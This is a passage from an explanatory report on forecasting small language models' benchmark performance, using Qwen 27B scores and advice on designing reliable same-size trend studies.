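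Pimpale and colleagues forecast only the performance of frontier models, and their method would need changes to work for small ones. It uses release date as a proxy for everything that improves over time, including the growing computation that goes into the largest models. Small models could follow a different trend line, and Elo ratings, which reflect users' preferences, might overstate how well small models do long tasks.

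A cruder method is to take the date of a frontier score and add the usual lag. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was then about 75%, so a small model should have reached 75% between February and August 2026. Qwen3.5-27B came out on 24 February with a reported 72.4%, which Qwen later revised to 75.0%, and Qwen3.6-27B reached 77.2% in April.

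This is encouraging but weak evidence. Epoch AI never made the forecast, and anyone who constructs it afterwards already knows the result. The lag estimate came mostly from question sets, and SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark on which small models may do unusually well.

Qwen's 27-billion-parameter series, which has three models with the same architecture, is the best available starting point for measuring a trend among models of the same size. The table shows how much the odds of success grew per 30 days between releases, based on Qwen's own scores.

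| Benchmark | February to April 2026 | April to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, desktop computer | 18% | 34% |
| SWE-bench Pro, software problems | 5% | 9% |
| AndroidWorld, phone | 16% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench, command line | 46% | 12% |

Progress sped up on three benchmarks, including OSWorld, but slowed sharply on the fourth, Terminal-Bench, where Qwen also switched from version 2.0 to 2.1 of the benchmark between the two periods. A forecast based on OSWorld alone would therefore contradict one based on Terminal-Bench alone, and three models are too few to determine which is right.

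### What a sound same-size trend requires

Adding generations makes the estimated trend much more precise. If generations are evenly spaced and each score has a standard error of 3 points, two generations give the average gain per generation to within about 8 points either way, three to within about 4, and five to within about 2. With three generations, it's also possible to see scores depart from a straight line, but it takes four or five to begin to distinguish a real change in pace from noise.

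All of the models should run in the same version of the same scaffold. One scaffold may suit some generations better than others, so a second is worth adding, with each trend reported separately. Desai and colleagues did something similar for models from a single period. They ran seven models in the public scaffold Terminus 2 and six configurations in the developers' own products, with five attempts at every task, and recorded the tokens each attempt used.

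Their benchmark, which has only 20 tasks, also shows why repeated runs can't replace a large set of tasks. Their formula treats attempts as independent, so it gives a standard error of 4.6 points for an agent that succeeds in 30% of its 100 attempts. But if the agent solved the same six tasks every time and failed the rest, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind would be about 10 points.

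The tasks should be new to every model in the series. Only the developers of recent models could have trained on a benchmark published in 2024, so an old public benchmark tends to make the trend too steep. The tasks also need to cover a wide range of difficulty. Otherwise the oldest models all score close to zero, the newest all score close to 100%, and only a few in the middle provide any information.

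Researchers should record reasoning tokens, total tokens, and both total and active parameters. Qwen3.8-27B doubled its score on one index when it reasoned more, so if each generation is allowed more tokens, the trend will reflect both better models and more work per task. Running every generation at two or three fixed token budgets would separate these effects. Mixture-of-experts models should count as the same size only if they match in both total and active parameters.

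Such a study needn't be expensive to run. Testing five generations of models, with five runs each on 175 tasks, would take 4,375 attempts. At the $0.93 per attempt that Xu and colleagues paid for Llama 3.3 70B, that would cost about $4,100, though reasoning models might cost several times more. Most of the effort would go into writing the tasks. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 hours to build their 175.
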